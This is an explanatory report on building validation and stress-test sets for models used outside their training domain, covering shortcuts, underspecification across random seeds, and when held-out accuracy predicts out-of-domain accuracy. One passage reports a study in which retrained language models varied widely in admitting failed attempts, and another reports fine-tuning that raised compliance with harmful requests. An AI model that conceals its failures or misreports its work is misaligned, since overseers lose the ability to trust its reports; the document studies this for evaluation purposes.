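# Building validation sets that test how a model behaves outside its training domain

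## What a validation set measures and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer program fits to examples. From ten thousand photographs labelled with the animal in each, for instance, the program can produce a rule for naming the animals in new photographs. To test the rule, developers keep some of the labelled examples out of the fitting, run the model on these held-out data and count its mistakes. The practice became standard after the late 1980s, when, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA began using scores on unseen data to judge whether the projects it funded were making progress.

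Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, but people often use a model at another hospital, with another camera, or three years later. Testing a model under those conditions requires deliberately chosen or written examples, and whoever provides them must first decide what a good model should do with them.

This report uses one invented example throughout. A hospital trains a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and the model gets 95% right on 2,000 held-out messages. Patients with urgent problems telephone during the day, so nearly all urgent messages but few routine ones arrive outside office hours. A rule that ignored the words and used only the time of sending would score almost as well as one that used what the patient wrote. The hospital can't tell from the 95% alone which of the two rules the model learned.

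### Three sets of examples

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes the standard definitions from a 1996 book by the statistician Brian Ripley. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They use the validation set to tune the model, for example to choose the size of a neural network, and more broadly to compare and revise candidates. They use the test set only to assess the finished model.

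Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the same division in a real study similar to the invented hospital example. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* compared tools for spotting medical hazards in text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers had 570 messages for training, 710 for validation and 2,000 for the final test. They used the validation messages to set the threshold at which a tool raises an alert, then froze the thresholds and ran the final test.

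Ripley's definitions specify what each set is for but not where its examples come from. Most developers draw the validation set at random from the same pool as the training data, but they could fill it with messages from a second hospital, or with messages that a nurse wrote for the purpose, and still use it to choose between models.

The word "validation" can mislead people who read across fields. In medical research it often means the final confirmation that a tool works, which machine-learning researchers call testing. Walston and colleagues point to a well-known 2016 paper on detecting diabetic eye disease that used "tuning set" for what machine-learning researchers call the validation set, and "validation set" for the test set. European law follows the machine-learning usage. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines validation data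 as data used for tuning and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market.

### What the score estimates

A random split sets aside 2,000 of the collected messages and leaves the rest for training. Chance alone decides which set each message goes into, so the two sets resemble each other. Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is drawn separately from the same unchanging source, and a random split is the practical way to get held-out data that are i.i.d. with the training data.

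The error on n held-out examples is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its right answer, and ℓ counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over everything the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating the first as a measure of the second. The held-out data must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them.

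The size condition is easy to meet. For a score of 95% on 2,000 messages, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so the hospital can expect between 94% and 96% on its next ten thousand messages, as long as the same kinds of patients keep writing in the same way. That is a strong result, and it is enough for some uses.

Held-out data can lose their independence from the training data when one patient's messages appear in both, because the model can then score well by learning that patient's habits. Basu and colleagues found this overlap for 41 of their 1,679 test patients, reported it, and ran a separate analysis without it. Repeated use of the same held-out data also weakens independence, but more gradually. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until some colour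 passes the significance test by luck. Repeatedly testing models on the same data can also produce a good score by luck. As a Google post on machine-learning competitions explains, a team that changes its model after seeing a held-out score makes the model depend on those data, and the score can keep rising while the model gets no better. Developers reuse a validation set by design, so they need a final test set that they don't use until they have chosen the model.

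### An average over unequal mistakes

Even with all three conditions in place, the score is an average that gives every example and every mistake the same weight. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object to both kinds of equal weighting in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. A system that is 99% accurate may have its worst faults in the remaining 1%, and misclassifying a pedestrian is a more serious error for a driving system than misclassifying a can on the street.

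Physicians found a hazard in 165 of the 2,000 Medicaid test messages. The accuracies below follow from the counts Basu and colleagues report. The first row is for a tool that never raises an alert.

| Tool | Hazards caught (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alerts at all | 0 | 0 | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model | 3 | 10 | 91.4% |
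| Claude Opus 4.7, another such model | 49 | 237 | 82.4% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 160 | 1,665 | 16.5% |

The useless tool ranks first by accuracy. The last tool catches nearly every hazard, but it raises an alert on more than nine messages in ten. Choosing among these tools requires deciding how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy is a poor basis for that choice because it counts the two errors equally.

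For the same reason, failures on rare cases barely change the overall score. If 20 of the invented hospital's 2,000 held-out messages are urgent ones sent by day, a model that gets all 20 wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

### Other domains and shortcuts

A domain is the set of conditions that produce a model's inputs, such as one hospital, one type of camera or one group of users. Inputs are out-of-domain when they come from conditions that the training data do not represent, such as messages from a second hospital where people write in instead of telephoning. In medicine, the usual out-of-domain test sets are temporal (collected at another time) or geographic (collected in another place). Real inputs and imitations of them can also belong to different domains. In the Medicaid study, 59.1% of the patients' messages contained colloquialisms, versus 19.5% of the scenarios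 that physicians had scripted for comparison, so a good score on the scripted scenarios would be weak evidence of how well a model handles patients' messages.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how a change of hospital affects models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

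The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH films did. Ranking the films by hospital alone already gave 0.861 on the pooled data. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the films from these two systems. Using the hospital to predict pneumonia was a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for a reason that does not hold in general.

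Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the sites, but they ran an experiment that isolates the difference in pneumonia rates. They drew new training groups, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia fixed and varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the score on held-out films from those two hospitals, but not on films from Indiana.

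Performance does not always drop measurably in a new domain. Models trained at one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

More held-out data can't expose a shortcut if it comes from the same source as the training data and the shortcut works throughout that source. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the pictures: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or use the position. A random split puts the same pattern in the training and validation sets,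 so all three rules would score well, even on a million more pictures from the same source. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes.

"Sent at night" is a shortcut of this kind, and real medical data contain many similar ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied the traces that a health system's routines leave in its records, across 272 common types of laboratory test.

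### A change in the inputs or a change in the right answer

A domain is a joint distribution over inputs x and their right answers y. It factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input turns up and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is given that input. A new domain can differ in either factor.

A covariate shift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y | x) the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, uses "data drift" for a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives.

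In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. The hospital keeps receiving the same messages, but the staff start treating "I have run out of insulin" as urgent instead of routine. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds prior probability shift, in which the share of each answer changes but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same. This would happen at the hospital if urgent messages of the familiar kinds doubled in number.

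The kind of change determines what the tester needs to replace. If only the inputs have changed, the old labels are still correct and the tester needs new inputs. If the right answers have changed, the tester needs new labels for the old held-out messages, because a model that still scores 95% against the old labels is failing.

The kind of change can depend on what counts as the input. Suppose the second hospital's patients send their urgent messages at noon. If the input x is the whole message, the words still determine the right answer and only the mix of inputs has changed, but if x is only the sending time, the right answer for "noon" has changed. A model that relies on the sending time therefore faces a change in the right answers, while the people who installed it believe that only the mix of inputs has changed.

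Some inputs have no single right answer. "My chest feels tight" may be urgent from one patient and routine from another, and the text doesn't show which. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) lets p(y | x) spread over several answers, whereas older theory often assumed one fixed answer for each input. This allows for noisy labels and for facts missing from the input.

### Requirements, stress tests and the order of work

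Validation on held-out data supports a guarantee only about a model's average performance on future data from the training source. Training can produce many models that perform equally well on such data but behave differently elsewhere, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. People have to state and test any other requirements for a model separately.

A requirement is a statement of what the model should do, precise enough for a test to show when the model violates it. For example, the hospital might require that changing only the time a message was sent does not change its label. A stress test evaluates the model on inputs designed to check one requirement that held-out data do not check. Here the tester could take urgent messages sent at night, change their timestamps to 11 a.m., and count how many the model now labels as routine.

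Thinking of that test requires knowing that the hospital's daytime emergencies come in by telephone. D'Amour and Heller (2021) make the general point in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that writing good requirements takes knowledge of where the model will be used and how its training data came about, and often takes an expert in the subject.

The work has six tasks. They start in this order, though the fourth regularly sends people back to the second.

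1. Check whether the held-out score already settles how the model will behave where people will use it.
2. Specify what a good model should do in the conditions that the score leaves open.
3. Construct inputs that test those requirements.
4. Inspect the model's outputs, and revise any requirement or input that turns out to be badly put.
5. Judge how far the people or programs marking the outputs can recognise a correct one.
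6. Decide from the results whether to use the model, change it or restrict it.

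## Checking whether the held-out score settles the model's behaviour

The hospital's 95% would settle how the model behaves on new messages if every model that could have scored 95% gave the same answers to them. Whether they do depends on how many different models the training could have produced, and how often their answers differ on messages unlike the held-out ones.

### The set of equally good models

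Training selects one rule f from a class F, for instance all the rules that one neural network can express with different parameter values. It looks for a low expected error R(f) on the distribution that produced the training data. Usually many rules come close to the lowest error. Together they form the set

F* = { f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ R(f₀) + ε }

where f₀ is the best rule in F and ε is a difference too small to matter. Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues define it formally, means that a training procedure could return many different members of F*. Held-out scores can't separate these rules, because R(f) is nearly the same for all of them.

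A large F* is harmless if its members give the same outputs. For example, swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. A large F* is a problem when its members differ on inputs that people care about. The hospital may then get a different rule from the one it wants, even if F* contains the one it wants.

Researchers were studying sets of similarly accurate models before anyone linked them to failures in new domains. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defined such a set around a baseline classifier and counted the cases on which its models disagree. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues trained sets of networks with nearly uniform accuracy on three datasets. On credit data, at least two of the networks gave conflicting predictions for 5.3% of the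 test cases. The share was about 10% for a type of network with a built-in estimate of its own uncertainty. These cases came from the training domain, so even there some predictions depended on which of the similarly accurate networks a lender chose.

### What disagreement implies for accuracy

Let d be the share of inputs on which two models, f and g, give different outputs. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those inputs add nothing to the difference between their error rates. Write a for the share of inputs on which only f is wrong, and b for the share on which only g is wrong. Then

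|R(f) − R(g)| = |a − b| ≤ a + b ≤ d

so the error rates differ by at most the share of inputs on which the models disagree. There is also a limit in the other direction. Two models that disagree can't both be right, which gives d ≤ R(f) + R(g). Watson-Daniels and colleagues illustrate how loose this leaves things: a model with 90% accuracy and one with 91% may disagree on as little as 1% of inputs or as much as 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) draws the practical conclusion that nobody can infer disagreement from test accuracy and that people have to measure it separately.

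Suppose the hospital trains twice and gets two models, A and B, that disagree on 0.1% of its own messages, or about two in a held-out set of 2,000. Their true accuracies can't differ by more than 0.1 points, while each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points (the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000). Scoring both models on the same messages removes most of that noise, but leaves only about two messages on which to compare them. With two such messages, even if the models were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that one model got both right and the other got both wrong.

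At the second hospital, patients also write in with daytime emergencies. If B relies on the sending time and A on the words, they might disagree on 30% of the messages there. Their accuracies could then differ by up to 30 points, say 95% against 65%. They could also be equal, if each model is right on half of the messages they disagree on.

Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the hospital can run both models on a week of the second hospital's messages before a nurse has graded any of them. A low count would rule out a large gap between A and B, but both models could still be wrong on the same messages.

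### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. It uses the standard model of an epidemic, in which s is the share of the population that can still catch the disease, i the share now infected, and r the share that has recovered:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

dr/dt = i/D

Here β is the rate at which one infected person passes on the disease when everyone else is susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The simulated data come from this model, so its form is exactly right and we only have to find β and D from the number of infections.

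At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and any values of β and D that give the same rate fit the early case counts equally well.

The pairs behave very differently later. Infections stop rising when βs = 1/D, that is, when s has fallen to 1/r₀, where r₀ = βD. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(r₀s), and integrating from the start of the epidemic (s ≈ 1, i ≈ 0) gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/r₀. Putting in s = 1/r₀ yields the height of the peak, a formula that Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives in the same way:

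peak i = 1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀

| β per day | D in days | Early growth rate β − 1/D | r₀ = βD | Infected at the peak | Infected in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% | 94% |

In a city of a million people, one forecast has about 15,000 infected at once and the other about 300,000. Holding back a random third of the early days as a validation set would not help choose between them, since both curves also pass through the held-back days. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error), the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

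Later data would separate the two pairs, because the growth rate is really βs − 1/D and s eventually falls. Once 5% of the population has caught the disease, the rate is 0.14 for the first pair and 0.185 for the second. Health services want the forecast sooner than that, so epidemiologists also use evidence other than case counts, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which narrow down D directly.

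The same difficulty arises in work on real diseases. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) considers an outbreak growing at 1/28 per day. Infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days all fit that growth rate, but they imply r₀ values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. By the formula above, infections would peak at about 6%, 15% and 23% of the population.

### Retraining with new random seeds

Nobody can write out F* for a large neural network the way one can list pairs of β and D, so D'Amour and colleagues draw samples from it, usually by changing the random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines the network's initial parameter values and the order of the training examples. People don't choose a seed for its effect on behaviour, so if behaviour changes with the seed, the data and the training settings did not determine that behaviour. The procedure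 has four steps.

1. Keep the data, the design of the model and the training settings fixed, and train again from several new seeds.
2. Score all the resulting models on the same held-out data and confirm that their scores are nearly equal.
3. Run all of them on a stress test, such as images from a camera that the training data did not include.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores. Check also whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score, and whether chance in a small test set could explain the spread.

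In step 4, a difference in stress-test results between models with equal held-out scores points to underspecification. A lower average does not, because if all the models lose 20 points, the new conditions may simply be harder, or all the models may share a flaw.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting photographs into categories. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so training had constrained the response to brightness far more than the response to pixelation. The ordinary held-out score did not clearly predict which copies would cope with pixelation.

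A larger network that had first trained on 300 million images did much better on pixelated photographs, at 55.5%, and its 30 copies varied less there, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But that was still about nine times the spread in its ordinary score, so the ordinary score didn't settle how any one copy would behave on those photographs. On photographs with altered contrast, its copies varied more than those of ResNet-50.

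The same experiment shows that models can disagree often and still be almost equally accurate. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from 113 categories, and on 50.9% of the photographs of those categories in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Their accuracy on ObjectNet averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. The copies misclassified most of the photographs, and because there were many wrong categories, they often chose different ones. The accuracy gap between two copies can't exceed the rate at which they disagree, but here it was far smaller.

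The medical experiment used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. The fifth set had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the researchers' test indicated that its smaller size was unlikely to account for the extra variation (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared how predicted probability related to the actual frequency of disease in two of the models. This relation was nearly identical for both models on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability could therefore refer different people depending on the seed.

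A similar test on ten models for skin conditions is weaker evidence. The researchers compared the models' accuracy across four patient skin types, and the variation between models looked larger than chance would produce in only one of them (p = 0.03). One such result in four comparisons is not very surprising, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

For language, they trained five copies of BERT, a widely used text model of the time, on general text. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 separate times, which means training it further on a narrower task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out sentence pairs. In the training data, pairs that share many words tend to be implications, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. This shortcut fails on a pair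 like "the nurse called the patient" and "the patient called the nurse". A stress test called HANS consists of pairs on which such shortcuts fail.

The models' accuracy on HANS varied far more than their held-out accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, so picking the model with the best held-out score would have been close to picking at random. On a test with misspelled words the correlation was 0.40, so the held-out score was some help there. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a team that checked one requirement would have learned little about the others.

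The same five BERT copies were also tested for gender stereotypes. After fine-tuning to judge how similar two sentences are, the models' agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", did the same for other professions, and correlated the results with the share of women in each job in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Accuracy hardly varied with the strength of the stereotype, so a developer could have chosen a model with a weak stereotype and lost almost no accuracy, but would have had to test for the stereotype to identify that model.

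Changing the seed is convenient but not essential to the method. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, each using different representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, and their performance there barely predicted their performance on other participants (rank correlation 0.135). The researchers also found underspecification in models that predict kidney injury from hospital records.

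### Language models since 2025

These experiments date from 2020, and developers now train much larger models in different ways. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. The checker usually scores only the answer, not the rest of the response.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to report when an attempt at an arithmetic puzzle had failed. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and reported between 26% and 90% of their failures. The solve rates were less closely matched than the scores in the image experiments, but the standard deviation of the reporting rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate, and 7.5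 times in a second small model, OLMo-2-1B.

Changes in rounding were enough to produce such differences. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so grouping the same calculations differently changes the last digits. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only this grouping. Reporting ranged from 19% to 85% across six variants, while rerunning one variant produced an identical model every time.

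They also tested the explanation by training models on examples in which some responses included the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to determine which. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses containing the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across models. In another version, each prompt carried a marker, A or B, and training tied the phrase to A. At the end of training, 19 of 20 models followed this rule perfectly. Both versions used the same phrase, so the variation came from how loosely the training had specified when to use it.

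It is still unclear how common this is in the models people use every day. The puzzles are artificial, and smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show the same large spread. Reporting still varied widely in larger Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but so did the solve rate.

Similar scores can also hide large differences when models are fine-tuned. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text made statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city by a code. To do well, a model had to learn roughly where the cities are. The models' final losses (a measure of prediction error during training) were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every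 model to calculate angles between cities, using sets of cities that were either all inside or all outside the Americas, and tested it on sets that mixed the two.

Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 7% to 50%. The median model reached 89% on ordinary held-out sets, where models that failed on the mixed sets often did as well as models that succeeded. The held-out score correlated with accuracy on the mixed sets at 0.51 across all the models, but a high score did not guarantee success on the mixed sets. A low loss before fine-tuning did not guarantee it either. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on the mixed sets, about as many as a random pick would give.

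To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, both reached 27% or 28% on mixed sets. Training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs left it at 7%, even though its outputs had moved closer to the good model's. The models differed in how they arranged the cities internally, and this difference barely showed in their outputs on ordinary training text. Copying representations also helped in Pythia, a family of real language models, but the 278-model comparison comes from the artificial world of cities.

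### When the training data reward the wrong rule

In all these cases, the training data were compatible with a better rule than the one some of the models learned. A different failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural, occurs when a bad rule fits the training data best. Their example is the skin-cancer model that relied on doctors' ink marks. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things the photograph doesn't show. If so, a model that ignores the ink would score worse on held-out photographs, so training for the best score leads every model to use it.

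The invented hospital could have either problem. As described so far, a model can reach the 95% score from the words alone, so the hospital could retrain a few times and keep a model that passes the timestamp test. But suppose the night staff had labelled every message on their shift as urgent, to be safe. The sending time would then predict the label better than the words do, and a model that read the words perfectly would score lower on the held-out data than one that used the time. Every retrained model would use the time, so the hospital would have to correct the labels.

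In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut built into the training data of reward models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use those scores to train the language model further, so the reward model's errors can spread. The reward models in this study took in an image, a question about it and an answer. The researchers trained one on each of three datasets of better and worse answers, and tested each on all three. The models picked the better answer 91.4% of the time on held-out data from their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two.

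To find out why, the researchers removed the images. Reward models trained without images scored on average only 1.2 points lower on held-out data than models trained with them, because the questions and answers alone contained enough clues. In one of the datasets, POVID, the worse answers were made by inserting false details into good ones, which often added descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model could learn to mark down irrelevant description without using the image. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on held-out POVID data but as low as 47.8% on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

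Models trained with the images used the same clues. Li and colleagues split the data from the other datasets by whether the text-only model answered correctly. The ordinary models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. The researchers then gave more weight in training to examples where the text alone was misleading. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on held-out data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. One would expect a small loss like this if the text clues had been raising accuracy on the held-out data. A developer who chose by held-out score would have kept the model that was less accurate on the other datasets.

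The hospital can easily copy their first check by training a model on only the sending times, not the text. If that model scores close to 95%, the held-out score can't rule out that the full model also relies on sending times, no matter how often the hospital retrains it.

The two failures can occur together. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on language models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds. Fine-tuning made every model more likely to comply with harmful requests under all five seeds, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Curating the data might reduce the increase shared across seeds, but finding where in that range an individual model falls would require testing that model.

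Reward models also vary with the seed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one frozen language model and the same training data, and differ only in a separately trained final part. They gave substantially different scores to the same responses, and constant offsets between the models didn't fully explain the differences. The practical effect depends on how often the ten would rank two responses differently, which can't be determined from the variance of the scores alone.

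### What retraining can miss

A wide spread between retrained models proves that the held-out score doesn't settle how the model behaves, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence that it does. D'Amour and colleagues call their procedure a conservative indicator because a few dozen seeds reach only a small part of F*, the set of models with near-optimal held-out scores.

The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position illustrates the most serious gap. If position is the easiest rule for that kind of network to learn, networks trained from fifty different seeds will all use it. Their predictions will agree on almost every input, and they will all fail when someone moves the shapes. A low score on a stress test is therefore a problem whether or not the models differ. If nobody thinks of moving the shapes, the networks will look both accurate and consistent.

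Good models can also be rare. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models scored 30% or more on mixed sets of cities. At that rate, a team that trained ten models would have about a 57% chance of getting none that scored this high. It might conclude that this kind of model can't learn the task, even though the same training procedure sometimes produces one that does much better.

Researchers have tried to search F* more deliberately by pushing models to find solutions that differ from one another, but this has proved hard. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one approach, training only on difficult examples, which either arrived at the same solutions as ordinary retraining or ran into misleading correlations in the data. The paper suggests finding structured subsets of the data in which different rules would give different predictions. In the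 hospital's case, those would be the few urgent messages that patients sent by day and the routine ones they sent at night, and someone would have to know to look for them.

Retraining a small model like the hospital's ten times may take a few hours of computing. For a large language model, even a second run can be infeasible, so developers often judge a training method by a single run. Feng and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because a method may reliably reproduce the behaviour it rewards while another behaviour varies by chance from run to run. Recommending a training method therefore requires several runs. A model still has to be tested itself before it is put into use, because stress test results from a model trained with another seed may differ.

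An update can also change a model's behaviour without changing its score much. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared a network trained on 95% of their credit data with one trained on all of it, 2.9% of the predictions differed, though accuracy was about the same. If the hospital retrains its model on new messages in June, it has to repeat the timestamp test, even if the model passed in March.

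## When held-out accuracy is a good enough guide

Retraining models and writing stress tests take time, and there is a good argument that many teams could skip both. A hospital choosing among several models only needs the one that does best on its own held-out messages to do best in a new domain too, even if that model's accuracy there is no longer 95%. This is roughly what happens in many published experiments.

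### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on more than 3,000 models, following three steps for each pair of domains.

1. Train many models on data from one domain, varying the type of model, its settings, the amount of data and the random seed.
2. Score every model on held-out data from that domain and on labelled data from the other domain.
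3. Plot each model as a point, with its held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and its out-of-domain accuracy on the vertical axis.

Miller and colleagues plotted models' out-of-domain accuracy against their held-out accuracy, and the points often lay close to a single rising line. R², the share of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models tested on a fresh collection of everyday photographs and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an input by its most similar training examples, often fell on the same line as modern neural networks.

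The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale the relation is

Φ⁻¹(A′) = a · Φ⁻¹(A) + b

where A is held-out accuracy and A′ is accuracy in the new domain. Take a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 95% held-out accuracy then gets 87% in the new domain, and one with 90% gets 78%. Both do worse, but they stay in the same order, as they would for any positive a. If the relation were exact, the hospital could choose its model from held-out scores alone.

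A larger study gives this advice some support. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 image networks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. Of all the measures on held-out data, plain accuracy best predicted out-of-domain accuracy. Nine network designs ranked in nearly the same order by average held-out error as by out-of-domain error. The same design had the lowest error on both (10.1% held-out and 36.4% out-of-domain), and another had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%).

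Held-out and out-of-domain accuracy followed a clear line for only some of the 172 pairs. For others, models with almost equal held-out accuracy differed widely in out-of-domain accuracy, or every model failed in the new domain, or the two accuracies were unrelated. But Wenzel and colleagues never found higher held-out accuracy systematically paired with lower out-of-domain accuracy, so they still recommend maximising held-out accuracy.

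### Why a change of domain can preserve the ranking

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how the line could arise. Suppose there are two classes, whose inputs scatter around the points μ and −μ with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the new domain shrink or stretch μ by a factor α, push it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The accuracy A′ in the new domain satisfies

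Φ⁻¹(A′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The first term gives the same line for every classifier, and the second is how far a particular classifier deviates from it. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero and all the classifiers stay near the line.

Real photographs are much more complicated, but the formula helps show when the line might not hold. The line depends on the change of domain having little to do with the features on which the candidate models differ. In the invented hospital example, the two are closely related, because the second hospital's patients send urgent messages by day and the candidate models may differ mainly in how much they rely on the sending time.

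Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

### Different designs and retrained copies

A line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy outside the training domain can fit closely across many designs even if retrained copies of one network vary widely. D'Amour and colleagues found that the accuracy of such copies on pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Suppose we plotted those copies among hundreds of other models, good and bad, whose accuracy on pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 15 points. If a typical model sat 2.4 points off the line, the line would still account for 1 − (2.4/15)², or about 97%, of the variation.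 Among the copies alone it would account for almost none, because their held-out scores are nearly equal and the line predicts nearly the same result for all of them.

The small held-out differences between copies are also mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on a standard set of small photographs and split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of the networks that scored best on one half beat the average network by only 0.02% on the other. Choosing the top-scoring copy would therefore have gained almost nothing, even in the training domain. However, Jordan found that copies differed in real quality on test data from a shifted distribution.

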